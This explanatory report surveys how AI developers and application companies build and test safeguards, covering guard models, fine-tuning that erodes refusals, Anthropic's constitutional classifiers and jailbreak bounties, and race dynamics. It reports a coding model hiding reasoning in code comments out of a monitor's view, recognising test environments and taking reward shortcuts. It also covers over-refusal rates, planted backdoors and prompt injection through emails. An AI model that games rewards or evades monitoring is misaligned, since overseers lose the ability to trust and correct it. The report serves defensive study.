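Moonshot's Kimi K3 is more capable at cyberattacks than GLM-5.2. In the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), testers gave it a 32-step simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 completed 17 steps on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest American models. It finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying. The simulated network had no active defenders, so the result doesn't show that it could break into a well-protected company. Irregular's *Assessing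 Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* also found it clearly better than GLM-5.2 at long attacks, but Kimi K3 solved none of the tasks in the hardest set.

Given these results, developers can't rely on OpenAI's 2025 finding that gpt-oss was safe to publish when they judge their own next release. Gpt-oss could not complete any simulated network attack without hints. A year later, an open-weight model from a company outside the large laboratories occasionally completed a long one, though on a different test.

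Less is known about the safeguards of the other developers' latest models. CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro covered ability and cost. ASPI's newsletter on Chinese AI, *AI Under Heaven—01*, reports that UK AISI found DeepSeek's cybersecurity safeguards very easy to get around. The Future of Life Institute credits Alibaba with a safety strategy involving both its Qwen and security teams, and recommends that Mistral improve its weak results on safety benchmarks. The institute's evidence predates Qwen3.8 and Mistral Large 4, so either company may have improved since.

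### Can openness make up for a small safety team?

Published weights let other people do safety work that the developer doesn't pay for. CAISI could test GLM-5.2 on its own servers, without Z.ai's permission or help. O'Brien and colleagues used an open-weight model to build their filter, and they published their own models so that others could study what removing knowledge does to a network. OpenAI needed its competitors' open models to judge how much gpt-oss would add to the existing risk. Open weights also have benefits beyond safety: *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026), from China's state news agency Xinhua, argues that such models give poorer countries affordable access to advanced AI and prevent a few companies from monopolising it.

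Mistral, which came last in the Future of Life Institute's index, reportedly objects that the index favours closed models. The objection has some merit, because one of the 37 indicators concerns how well a company protects its safeguards from fine-tuning, which is far harder once the weights are public. But companies with open weights can still publish a safety framework, protect whistleblowers and answer the institute's survey. Alibaba and Z.ai also release open-weight models, and both scored more than twice as high as Mistral, so any bias against open models can't be the only reason for Mistral's position.

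Outside institutions can also supply experts that a small company lacks, such as biologists who can judge whether a model's answer would help someone cause harm. Chinese developers don't have to depend on foreign governments for this. The Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, whose founding dean, Yi Zeng, was one of the index's reviewers, can download the same weights as CAISI. It may also find it easier than an American agency would to discuss a sensitive result with a Chinese company.

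Outside research makes a developer's models safer only if the developer uses it. The clearest evidence of that would be for a company to describe a flaw outsiders had found, explain how it changed the next model, and let the same people test the new version. The outside tests described here don't provide that evidence. CAISI reported security shortcomings in DeepSeek's models in 2025, and UK AISI found weak cyber safeguards in 2026, but the two bodies ran different tests, so DeepSeek may have fixed some of the earlier problems. GLM-5.2 resisted hijacking better than other open-weight models. That could reflect lessons from outside research or only Z.ai's own work on making agents reliable.

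Moonshot's release of Kimi K3 shows how little time a developer can have to respond to a safety assessment. The company made the model available on 16 July 2026 and published the weights on 27 July. UK AISI and CAISI released their assessment on 23 July, which left four days to fix the safeguards or postpone the release of the weights. Offering a model through a controlled service first is sensible and requires no research team, but the developer needs to allow enough time for testing and be willing to change its plans, because people can keep using the old model even if the next one fixes its flaws.

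## What can application companies do about models they did not train?

An application company can limit what a model can do inside its product, screen the text going in and out, and test the finished system with its own tools and users. Most of this takes good engineers rather than safety researchers. The company has much less control over the model itself, and further training an open-weight model can weaken the safeguards the original developer built in.

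### Renting a model or running one

A company that uses a model through a provider's interface sends text to the provider's servers and receives text back. If the model's weights are open, the company can instead download them and run the model on processors it owns or rents.

| | Provider's interface | Downloaded weights |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning text | Often only a summary | All of it |
| Internal activations | Usually no access | Full access |
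| Further training | Only what the provider offers | Any method the company can afford |
| Filters and misuse monitoring | The provider can run its own, and the company can add more | The company has to supply them |
| Changes to the model | The provider can update or withdraw it | The model stays the same until the company replaces it |

An application company writes the model's standing instructions, chooses its tools and decides which actions need a person's approval. These decisions can prevent harm even when the model misbehaves. An agent with no access to the company's bank account can't send money to a fraudster, even if the fraudster persuades it to try.

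The European Open Source AI Index lists final weights for Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, but no training code or base model weights. A company that builds on Kimi K2.5 can examine and change the model, but can't look up which training examples taught it to refuse requests.

An application company can compare how different models behave before it chooses one. In tests for *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b complied with at most about 1% of harmful requests, but it refused 32–45% of their harmless counterparts. The open model Olmo complied with none of the harmful requests in one English test, but with up to 13.7% after translation. A company whose customers use several languages would need to test models in each of those languages.

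A provider's terms may leave important checks to the customer. The *Grok 4.5 Model Card* from SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) rules out autonomous high-stakes decisions in fields such as medicine, law and finance without human oversight and expert validation. The customer has to find those experts and decide what they should validate. The customer may also have to repeat the work on another model at short notice, as Cursor would have if OpenAI had cut off its access in November.

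### How a guard model works

A guard model can screen requests and answers with either kind of access. In a chatbot, this can take three steps.

1. The guard reads the user's request and decides whether it breaks the policy. If it does, the system blocks it or shows a warning.
2. The main model answers any request that passes.
3. The guard reads the request and the answer together, and the system withholds the answer if the guard labels it unsafe.

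The last step can catch a harmful answer to an innocent-looking question, but the user has to wait while the guard reads.

Guards differ in whose policy they apply. Meta's Llama Guard and Alibaba's Qwen3Guard use fixed risk categories, while OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard applies a policy that the user supplies, according to *BabelSafe* (2026). Llama Guard 4 accepts text or images and labels them "safe" or "unsafe", with a category of harm, as *SalamahBench* (2026) explains. Fixed categories save the work of writing a policy, but a custom policy can include rules specific to one product. A pharmacy might let its chatbot explain dosages but forbid it to recommend changing a prescription. Someone who knows the business has to write that rule and test it on difficult cases.

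Many guards also let a company choose how cautious to be. Chu, Wang and Huang (2026), in *TWGuard*, calculated a risk score from the first word of Llama Guard's output, which is either "safe" or "unsafe":

s = p if the word is "unsafe", and s = 1 − p if the word is "safe"

Here p is the probability the guard gave to the word it wrote. If it writes "safe" with a probability of 70%, the score is 0.3. A company that blocks scores above 0.5 would allow the request, but one that blocks scores above 0.2 would not. Lowering the threshold catches more harmful requests but blocks more harmless ones. Qwen3Guard offers a simpler choice because it has a third label, "controversial", which a company can block (strict mode) or allow (loose mode).

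Chu and colleagues at the Taiwanese company Chunghwa Telecom tested Llama Guard 3 on 665 Taiwanese prompts, a fifth of them unsafe. It missed 43.6% of the unsafe prompts and wrongly flagged 2.6% of the safe ones. Its F1 score, which reflects both kinds of error, was 0.68.

The same guard would have a lower F1 score in a product where harmful requests are rarer. Suppose 1,000 of a company's 100,000 daily requests are harmful and the error rates stay the same. The guard would catch 564 harmful requests, miss 436 and block about 2,600 harmless ones. Fewer than one in five blocked requests would be harmful, and the F1 score would fall to about 0.27. A company that chooses a guard by its published F1 score may therefore annoy far more customers than it expected.

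### Free guard models compared

*TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 guards on English and Chinese prompts, and on four models' reasoning and answers to those prompts. *UbuntuGuard* (Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues, 2026) tested eight guards on conversations in which an AI assistant either followed or broke a written policy. The conversations were based on questions from African professionals such as doctors, teachers and lawyers, and were translated into ten African languages. Neither group was promoting its own guard. The table shows F1 scores out of 100.

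| | Llama Guard | gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | Qwen3Guard-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| General test: English prompts | 69 | 86 | 87 |
| General test: Chinese prompts | 57 | 90 | 92 |
| General test: reasoning text | 51 | 80 | 76 |
| General test: final answers | 63 | 81 | 84 |
| Written-policy test: all in English | 50 | 97 | 64 |
| Written-policy test: African-language conversations, English policy | 45 | 85 | 30 |
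| Written-policy test: all in African languages | 38 | 78 | 42 |

The general test results are for Llama Guard 4, and the written-policy results are for Llama Guard 3. The 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3 scored 73 on the general test's prompts and Llama Guard 4 scored 67, so the newer version is not necessarily better.

On the general test, gpt-oss-safeguard and Qwen3Guard scored similarly, well ahead of Llama Guard. The small gap between the two leaders means little, partly because three other AI models, including one of Alibaba's, labelled most of the test data by majority vote. The written-policy test favours gpt-oss-safeguard, since a guard with fixed categories isn't designed to apply new rules. But ordinary models could apply the rules too, and Llama 3.1 8B, which is not a guard, scored 96 in English. A company might therefore get good results by giving its policy to a model it already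 runs.

Guards' performance also varies greatly between languages. In a small comparison for *Layer-wise Swapping for Generalizable Multilingual Safety* (2026), Alibaba's guard matched human judgements on all 50 Korean examples but only 70% of the Swahili ones. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025) found that guards consistently did worse on Southeast Asian languages and topics than their English results suggested. Translating the policy can lower performance further. The 120-billion-parameter gpt-oss-safeguard scored 81 on African-language conversations when the policy was in English, but 52 when it was in the language of the conversation.

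A guard model that supports a language may still misclassify local uses of it. About 69% of the unsafe prompts that Llama Guard 3 missed in Taiwan were phrased as a rhetorical question common in local internet slang. In strict mode, Qwen3Guard wrongly flagged 21 safe prompts, 18 of them about politics, including a request for a neutral statement on the war in Ukraine in the voice of Taiwan's president. Loose mode cut the false alarms to about a third but had a lower F1 score. *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026), which presents a competing guard, reports that loose mode did better in a multilingual test, averaging 87 against 79 for strict mode.

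A guard's main type of error can also differ between tests. Gpt-oss-safeguard wrongly flagged 7.0% of safe Taiwanese prompts, more than any other guard in that comparison, but in the general test it mainly erred by missing harmful content.

Adapting a guard model can help a lot and doesn't require a large team. Chu and colleagues trained Llama Guard 3 on 16,267 Taiwanese examples using a single graphics processor. The adapted guard missed 6% of unsafe prompts, down from 43.6%, and wrongly flagged 0.2% of safe ones. A version trained on only 1,078 examples missed 2.3% and wrongly flagged 1.7%. The test prompts came from the same collection as the training examples, so both versions would probably do worse on new material. Labelling is the hardest part to copy because it needs people who know the local language and can agree on what to block. A company that can't label examples on a large scale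 can still use published tests to pick two or three guards, then compare them on a few hundred of its own customers' requests.

### What guard models miss

Some guard models don't cover the risk a company is worried about. Google's ShieldGemma screens for sexual content, dangerous content, hate and harassment. *To Lie or Not to Lie?* (2026) found that the largest ShieldGemma model flagged 6% of misinformation prompts in English and none in Igbo, which is unsurprising because ShieldGemma has no category for misinformation.

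Attackers can also disguise their requests. Wu and colleagues included prompts encoded with simple ciphers, and the best guard for reasoning text scored 39 on these, compared with 84 overall.

A more serious gap is that a guard looking for harmful content can miss a model that pursues the wrong goal through harmless-looking steps. *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes two examples from a coding model that Cursor trained. In some training tasks, Cursor deleted a feature from a program and had the model write it again. The model once found a leftover cache file and worked out its format to recover part of the deleted code. Another time, it decompiled a program file to reconstruct a missing interface. Programmers do such things for legitimate reasons, so the guard would have flagged nothing. Cursor found the shortcuts with what it called "agentic monitoring tools".

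A customer service agent told to reduce the number of open complaints could do something similar by closing complaints without solving them. A better guard model would not help, because the agent could do this using only polite messages and permitted actions. The company could detect it by asking customers whether their problems were solved, or by using a monitor that reads the agent's reasoning and compares its actions with the purpose of the task.

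### Further training can weaken safeguards

Many application companies train open-weight models further to suit their products. *SafeGene* (2026) measured how much this can weaken safeguards, using models from five families and four ordinary tasks. The average success rate of attacks rose from 32.2% to 39.9%. Adding a safety adapter, a small set of extra weights, then reduced it to 28.4%, below the original rate, without making the models less accurate at their tasks.

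*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) cites research finding that training on as few as 100 harmless examples can severely weaken a model's safeguards. Filtering the training data for toxic text can't prevent this, because the examples contain none. The choice of examples also matters. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) describes earlier work in which researchers selected harmless examples that resembled harmful ones in a model's internal calculations. Training on those examples made the model less safe.

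One explanation is that safety training mainly affects the first few words of an answer, a finding summarised in *Beyond Token-Level Guidance* (2026). If a model refuses largely because it has learned to begin with a refusal, training it on thousands of answers that begin by helping could weaken that tendency. Researchers have also seen safeguards weaken in models adapted for biomedicine, finance and law.

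A company may not notice that training has made a model less safe, because its product tests can improve at the same time. *SPQR* (2025) found that harmful behaviour returned in image generators after harmless training, even though their quality held steady or improved. The simplest precaution is to run the same safety tests before and after training. A separate guard model also provides some protection, since training the main model doesn't change it.

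*Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) describes a supply-chain risk for organisations that reuse publicly shared adaptations of a model without repeating the original safety work. An adapted model with "Qwen" or "Llama" in its name may no longer behave like the version that Alibaba or Meta tested.

### What Cursor tested

Cursor built Composer 2 from Kimi K2.5 before SpaceX bought the company. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) explains that the company also considered Z.ai's GLM-5 and DeepSeek V3.2, and chose Kimi K2.5 partly on the basis of three coding evaluations. Cursor then trained the model on a large amount of text, mostly code, before using reinforcement learning in simulated sessions where the model could edit files, run commands and search the web. The model's score on Cursor's own coding benchmark rose from 36.0 to 61.3.

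Some of Cursor's published tests are relevant to safety. One measured whether the model changed code when the user had only asked a question, and another measured how it responded to interruptions. But none of the evaluations in the main text covers jailbreaks, refusal of harmful requests, or resistance to hidden instructions in the files the model reads. Cursor may have run such tests without publishing them.

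Safety tests of Kimi K2.5 would be a poor substitute for tests of Composer 2. Cursor trained the model on far more than 100 examples, so its refusals could have changed considerably. Its coding ability did change, so an earlier test of its hacking ability could understate what Composer 2 can do. Cursor also penalised long reasoning, which researchers have warned could make reasoning text less informative. At one point during training, the model began putting long chains of thought in code comments, where a monitor that reads only the designated reasoning text would miss them.

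Cursor's staff noticed behaviour that safety researchers study. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Federico Cassano, the research lead for Composer 2, said the model sometimes recognised that it was in a fake environment and tried tricks to earn a higher reward. A company without a separate safety team can therefore detect this kind of problem, at least when it interferes with training a good product.

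Cursor has since worked on models with more extensive published safety testing. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that SpaceXAI trained Grok 4.5 alongside Cursor and offered it on every Cursor plan. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* covers jailbreaks, child safety, weapons, self-harm, honesty and flattery for a later model developed with Cursor. Those results don't apply to Composer 2, a different model.

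### Dividing the work

It makes sense for the provider to run tests whose results depend mainly on the model, such as tests of whether it can help make a biological weapon, resists common jailbreaks or deceives users. Biology tests need specialists and often a version of the model that doesn't refuse, which most customers of a closed model can't get. It would also be wasteful for thousands of companies to repeat the same tests.

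The provider can't test what depends on a customer's product. A travel company that lets an agent change bookings needs to answer questions such as these:

- Can the agent cancel a trip or issue a large refund without a person's approval?
- Can hidden instructions in a hotel's email make it reveal another customer's details?
- Does it treat a confused or distressed customer appropriately?
- How many genuine requests does the guard model block?

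The company can build a copy of its system with invented customers and have staff try to make the agent do something harmful. Cassano's observation is a good reason to make the copy realistic. The company should also save the tests and rerun them when the provider updates the model or the company's engineers add a tool.

A company that further trains an open-weight model takes on the job of checking the model's refusals, its resistance to jailbreaks, and any dangerous abilities the training might have improved. If the company can't do those checks, it could leave the weights unchanged and adapt the model through instructions and tools.

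Both sides also need information from each other. The provider knows how the model has failed in testing, while the application company sees how it fails with customers. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that companies at different points in the supply chain share little information, which makes it harder to tell which risks are most likely or most serious.

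They also identify a lack of evidence on how well safeguards work in practice for different groups, including small and medium-sized companies. The examples here do little to fill that gap, because Chunghwa Telecom has its own laboratories and Cursor could afford to train a model with a trillion parameters. Neither shows whether a company with 20 employees tests its chatbot in the languages its customers speak, or whether anyone there reads the guard model's alerts.

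Application companies could do a good deal without waiting for more research. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) raises the concern that some AI incidents may continue even though established technical practices could prevent them. For example, a company could require a person's approval before an agent deletes customer data, which takes an engineer to implement and a manager willing to accept the delay.

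## What happens to findings that only well-staffed laboratories can use?

Other developers usually get a simpler version of such a finding, or a rule based on it. A few findings spread to nearly every developer because they also make products better. Some people therefore worry that safety research could backfire, because careful companies would adopt expensive measures and slow down, letting careless ones get ahead.

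### Why findings fail to transfer

Some findings help only a company that controls a model's training. Cursor, for example, could not use the data filtering that O'Brien and colleagues tested, because it built Composer 2 from a model that Moonshot had already trained.

Some findings require either a lot of computing power or staff who can find a cheaper method. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind trained probes to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks. Probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones. Training them on long prompts would have cost more than ten times as much, so the team designed a probe that relies on the highest-scoring parts of a prompt instead of averaging over all of it. This makes it easier to detect a short harmful passage in a long, otherwise harmless document. A company without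 staff who could design such a probe would have to pay the higher cost or accept a weaker one.

Private usage data can also be essential. Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* reports that a new jailbreak filter refused 0.05% of harmless requests, or one in 2,000, over a month of real Claude traffic. A start-up with 10,000 requests a month would expect about five refusals, too few to adjust a filter with any precision.

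Companies sometimes withhold details from their published research. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the first version of Anthropic's filter but omits some details for security. This is a sensible precaution, but it makes the system harder for other developers to copy.

Practised judgement may be the hardest thing to copy. When Anthropic paid outsiders to attack that filter, one submission appeared to defeat it completely. Sharma and colleagues traced the result to a software error that let some text through after the filter had flagged it. They also found that many of the best-scoring submissions had exploited the grading method rather than the filter. A company that looked only at the scores would have tried to fix the filter instead of the software error and the grading method.

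### How constitutional classifiers work

Anthropic's filters are guard models trained on examples generated from written rules, which the company calls a constitution. Sharma and colleagues built the first version in four steps:

1. They wrote rules listing permitted and forbidden content. For example, the filter should allow explanations of high-school chemistry but block advice on purifying restricted chemicals.
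2. A model without refusal training wrote requests covering these categories, then harmful and harmless answers to them. Another model removed any accidental refusals.
3. Software varied the examples by translating them, paraphrasing them and adding known jailbreak techniques. A model also invented new jailbreaks.
4. The team trained two language models on the results, along with a large collection of harmless text. One checks the user's request. The other scores the answer after every token and stops it if the score gets too high.

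The rules about permitted content help keep the filter from blocking every question that mentions a dangerous subject. If a new threat appears, staff can change the rules and generate new examples without collecting real attacks first.

In the first test, 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours trying to find a universal jailbreak for the prototype, a single method that would get detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions. Nobody succeeded. But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary Claude traffic, so Anthropic could not have used it in a product. The first practical version refused far fewer requests.

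The successor, which Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, uses a linear probe to check every conversation as Claude writes. The probe costs almost nothing to run because Claude has already computed the activations it reads. It sends about 5.5% of traffic to a separate classifier, which reads the request and the answer together. For these conversations, the system combines the two scores:

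z_final = 0.55 · z_probe + 0.45 · z_classifier

Each z is a score before it is converted into a probability. The two detectors tend to make different mistakes, so combining them works better than using either alone.

| | First practical version (2025) | Successor (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Result against attacks | Blocked more than 95% of machine-generated attacks, compared with 14% for Claude alone | One serious weakness found in about 198,000 attempts by human testers |
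| Refusals | 0.38 percentage points more than Claude alone | 0.05% of traffic |
| Extra computing cost | 23.7% | About 1% |

The 2025 figures cover only chemical weapons. When Sharma and colleagues applied the improved method to rules that also covered biological, nuclear and radiological weapons, it refused about 1.74% of traffic. In a public demonstration limited to chemical weapons, 339 people spent about 3,700 hours attacking the system. Four got answers to all eight questions, one of them with a universal jailbreak, according to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025).

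The successor may also have improved less than the table shows. Anthropic says the refusal rate fell by 87%, from 0.38% to 0.05%. But Cunningham and colleagues measured a rate of only 0.073% for their own version of the older design, which would make the drop about a third.

Testers found 13 serious weaknesses in the older design in 695,000 attempts. At that rate, they would have found about 3.7 in 198,000 attempts, with roughly a 12% chance of finding one or none by luck. Expert testers outside the bounty programme also found universal jailbreaks in an intermediate version, although this took substantial effort and automated tools. The evidence that the amount of computing needed has fallen is much clearer.

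### What another developer would have to rebuild

A company that wanted the whole system would need:

- rules suited to its own products, and a capable model that doesn't refuse to write the harmful training examples
- a probe trained on its own model, since Anthropic's works only with Claude
- enough real traffic to decide when the filter should block an answer
- software that can stop an answer partway through
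- skilled people to keep attacking the system, and staff who can judge what the attacks show

The last item is a continuing expense. Anthropic paid $95,000 in the first bounty programme and $55,000 after the public demonstration. *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025) reports that Anthropic then moved participants to another invitation-only programme for Claude Opus 4. A second-tier developer could afford these sums and has engineers who could build most of the system. An application company that rents a closed model couldn't build the probe because it has no access to the activations.

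### Who has used the finding so far?

Anthropic has not released the classifiers' weights. The company Astroware AI and an Indian university built a simpler open version, *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026). They expanded the rules to 2,940 subcategories and generated about 1.26 million examples in 46 languages. For each harmful subcategory, they wrote harmless counterparts on the same topic with similar vocabulary, so that the model would have to learn to recognise intent rather than alarming words.

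Training the larger of the two models took 31 hours on two Nvidia H100 processors. The smaller one took eight hours and reached an average F1 score of 90.9 on seven public tests, compared with 87.0 for the best of the other guards. These are the developer's own results, but they suggest that a small team can turn the central idea into a useful tool.

The tool covers much less than Anthropic's system. It screens requests but not answers, and has no probe. It also wrongly flagged 4.3% of the harmless test prompts. That figure isn't directly comparable with Anthropic's 0.05%, because the tests include many borderline cases. A company would still need to try the tool on its own customers' requests before letting it block any. OpenAI's open-source monitorability tests also package a finding as a tool, and whoever adopts them must likewise do some of the work.

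Google DeepMind adopted more of the underlying research. Kramár and colleagues built on Anthropic's published work on probes and found that a probe combined with a language model made fewer errors than either alone, even though the language model had to check only 8% of cases. Their findings helped Google put probes into Gemini. They wrote the paper as a case study for other developers, but even their strong research team found long prompts difficult, and their techniques did little against attackers who adapt to the defence. The company that could use Anthropic's research most fully already did similar research itself, as Cohen and Levinthal's theory would predict.

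Usage data is harder to share because it contains people's private conversations. In *We still don't know how people are really using AI*, Guo reports researchers' complaints that companies release only the data they want others to see. Anthropic has begun to offer a little more access. Its *Enabling independent research* describes a 2026 pilot in which three outside institutions designed their own studies of Claude's use and ran them using a tool that protects users' privacy. However, the pilot doesn't give another developer the traffic it would need to tune a filter.

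### Why reinforcement learning from human feedback spread

Reinforcement learning from human feedback is the main historical example of a safety technique that spread because it improved products. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published an influential version in 2017, partly to train AI systems on goals that people can recognise but can't easily write down. People compare pairs of outputs, and a separate reward model learns to predict which one they will prefer:

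P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

Here r is the reward model's score for an output, and σ is the same sigmoid function that linear probes use. If answer A scores one point higher than answer B, the model predicts that people will choose A about 73% of the time. The developer then uses reinforcement learning to train the main model to give answers that score highly.

In 2022 OpenAI found that people preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those from the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. ChatGPT, released later that year, used the same approach. Nearly all leading developers now use this method or a variant in which another AI system makes some of the comparisons. Even companies that weren't worried about dangerous AI had a reason to adopt it, because customers could see that the model followed instructions better.

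However, commercial pressure favours benefits that customers notice. People may prefer a flattering or confident answer to a correct one, and comparing answers does not reveal whether a model is hiding its intentions. Greater reliability may also have made companies more willing to release more capable models. The method's success therefore doesn't mean that the market will spread protections against rarer or less visible dangers.

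### Findings that become norms

A developer can also follow advice based on a finding without applying the research itself. For example, the Frontier Model Forum advises against training reasoning text to look nice, and a company can follow that advice without repeating OpenAI's experiments. Z.ai endorses a similar principle.

Norms can become weaker as they spread. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy was an early safety framework, and other developers later published their own. The essay *Have we already lost?* argues that many of these were much less strict or less specific, and that many companies' policies never mention withdrawing a model. It also says xAI had plausibly violated its own policy by early 2026. A company that publishes a framework may therefore have accepted the general idea but not the part that would cost it money.

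### Should large laboratories release small copies of their models?

In October 2025, four researchers at the company Martian proposed a way to let outsiders develop methods for closed models. In *Position*, Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues (2025) argue that governments should require any laboratory that releases a frontier model to publish a small "analog" of it within one to three months. The analog would have 0.5–5% as many parameters as the original. The laboratory would train it on the same data with a closely matching design, then train it further to imitate the larger model. Anyone could examine and modify it under an open-source licence.

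This could help with two of the barriers, access to training and undisclosed details, because laboratories would have to publish their training scripts or equivalent documentation. It would not help with private usage data. Researchers would still need experience to interpret what they found, but they could get it by working with the analog.

The proposal depends on whether methods developed on a small model work on a much larger one. Upadhyay and colleagues cite experiments with steering vectors, which are lists of numbers that engineers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour. In one experiment, researchers planted a hidden bad behaviour in several models and found a vector that suppressed it in one with half a billion parameters. After they translated the vector for two larger models, the trigger produced the behaviour less than 5% of the time, down from nearly 100%. One of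 those models came from a different family, so a second-tier developer might also be able to transfer some methods to its own models.

But the larger models in that experiment had only 1.5 billion and 3 billion parameters. Another study transferred vectors from models with 1 billion or 3 billion parameters to one with 8 billion. A frontier model would be 20 to 200 times the size of its analog, a much bigger jump. It might also behave in ways that a small model can't, as Upadhyay and colleagues acknowledge. A small model too weak to carry out a long deception would be a poor test of a method for detecting one.

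The estimated cost of an 8-billion-parameter analog is $92,759, including $70,053 for 5,700 processor-hours of basic training. This looks too low if the analog has to use all the same data as the model it imitates. On Nvidia H100 processors running at 40% of their maximum speed, 5,700 hours would cover only about 170 billion tokens. Training on 15 trillion tokens would cost about $6 million at the same prices. A large laboratory could still afford that, but it might object less to the cost than to giving competitors a model that imitates its best one.

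Upadhyay and colleagues also point to Meta's open Llama models, which more than 60 peer-reviewed safety studies have used. That shows how much researchers value access to a model's weights, but it is weaker evidence for the proposal because the Llama models were not small copies of a secret larger one.

### Can safety research make AI more dangerous?

*Technical AI Safety Research Plausibly Increases P(doom) Absent Vastly More Advocacy*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that safety research can raise the overall risk if companies are free to ignore it. "P(doom)" is slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe. The argument has four premises:

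1. Developers with more capable AI will improve it faster than those with less capable AI.
2. Careful developers will make slower progress than careless ones.
3. Careless developers are more likely to cause a catastrophe.
4. Without strong advocacy and policy work, careful developers will adopt more new safety measures than careless ones.

If all four are true, each costly new measure slows mainly the careful companies. Careless companies take the lead, attract more investment and use their better models to speed up their research. The essay concludes that strong safety research with weak policy could be worse than weak research with weak policy, because with weak research the careful companies would at least stay close enough to win.

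AI developers' leads over their competitors haven't grown consistently so far. Open-weight models have stayed about four months behind closed ones this year and have narrowed the gap in cybersecurity. *Have we already lost?* notes that Anthropic competes with OpenAI despite having less computing power, while xAI and Meta have plenty but have struggled to match them. Leads could become more durable if AI takes over more of the research, since the company with the best model would then also have the best AI researcher.

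The premise that safety measures slow developers down is perhaps the weakest, according to the essay. Anthropic is an awkward case for it because the company has published more safety papers than its rivals and still competes for the lead. But it might have moved even faster without that work, so its success doesn't prove that safety measures don't slow developers down. The essay also mentions a different kind of disadvantage. After a dispute with the US Defense Department, the government designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, which prevented federal contractors from using its products.

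How far a safety measure sets a company back depends mostly on the measure. If progress is proportional to the resources a company spends on development, a measure that takes 1% of those resources would leave it less than four days behind after a year. A three-month delay to test a model before release would be almost as long as the current gap between open and closed models. The prototype of Anthropic's filter would have driven customers away, but the latest version adds about 1% to the cost of running a model and doesn't need to delay research.

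Formal models of AI races show what could happen if developers must give up a lot of performance for safety, but they don't measure how much developers actually give up. *International Races for Risky Technologies* (2022) identifies three things that affect how far competing states cut corners: the severity of the trade-off between safety and performance, the states' relative technical knowledge, and their hostility to each other. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises a model in which two companies share the risk of a disaster. The companies can keep racing indefinitely when the risk is low but not when it is high, and hidden capabilities make it harder for them to hold a slower pace.

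With equally capable models, a careless developer is almost certainly more dangerous than a careful one. But careful developers can also make serious mistakes, as OpenAI and Anthropic did when they accidentally exposed models' reasoning to their reward systems. Anyone who wants to help the safer company win should consider how much more careful it is than its rivals. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023), which uses a formal model, finds that subsidising a much more careful developer often improves safety, but subsidising one that is only somewhat more careful can often reduce it.

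Adoption is clearly uneven for expensive or demanding measures, as companies' different records on internal monitoring and safety frameworks show. It is much more even for reinforcement learning from human feedback, which nearly all developers use. The premise that adoption is uneven, and the argument that depends on it, therefore hold only for some research.

A careful developer that falls behind might also become less careful, which the essay doesn't discuss. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), pairs of people chose repeatedly between a safe move that advanced them one step and an unsafe one that advanced them 1.5. Unsafe moves also increased the player's own risk of a setback after winning or tying. The 338 participants were more likely to choose the unsafe move after their opponent had, and being behind also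 seemed to encourage it.

This is only suggestive evidence about companies. The experiment did not support the researchers' original hypotheses, and they found these patterns in later exploratory analysis. The effect of being ahead or behind was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest versions of that analysis. Still, if AI companies behave similarly, a company that is alone in adopting a costly measure may eventually drop it.

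### Cheap techniques and binding rules

The argument from uneven uptake is a good reason to make safety techniques cheaper, because careless companies gain little advantage by skipping a measure that costs almost nothing. The essay accepts that research could bring this about by reducing the computing power needed for safety testing. The argument applies even less to techniques that customers want, since a company that refuses to use them has a worse product. Business customers might demand a filter that rarely blocks harmless requests, but they probably wouldn't demand a test for hidden misbehaviour, because they can't easily see the benefit.

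Governments can also require careless companies to adopt measures they would otherwise ignore. The essay favors this outcome, and favors expanding policy work without cutting research budgets. Policy work and research support each other, because lawmakers can't sensibly require a test that nobody has developed, and they need evidence that companies can meet a requirement at a reasonable cost. Requiring a jailbreak filter is much easier to justify now than when the best one added 23.7% to computing costs.

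A rule based on the large laboratories' methods could suit other companies poorly. If a law required every developer to build a filter like Anthropic's, smaller companies would need tools or outside help to comply. The law would also do little about open-weight models, because their users can remove the filter.

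## Can outside testers, automated tools or AI researchers replace an in-house team?

A developer can hand much of its safety testing to outsiders and software, and AI agents can now fix some of the failures that tests reveal. But the developer still needs a few people of its own to decide what to test, notice when a result is misleading, work out how to respond and persuade the company to act.

### Who tests models before release?

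External evaluators are organizations, such as government institutes, nonprofits and contractors, that test another developer's models. In its July 2026 survey, the Future of Life Institute asked companies to identify who had tested their best public model before release and to describe the terms.

| | OpenAI (GPT-5.5) | Google DeepMind (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | Meta (Muse Spark) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testers | CAISI, UK AISI, Apollo Research, SecureBio, Irregular, Gray Swan, FAR.AI | Apollo Research, Dreadnode, Vaultis and others | Scale AI, Handshake AI, Apollo Research, Irregular, SecureBio, Deloitte, Faculty AI, Frontier Design |
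| Highest level of access | A helpful-only version, with its reasoning text if needed | The model with relevant safety filters switched off | A helpful-only version |
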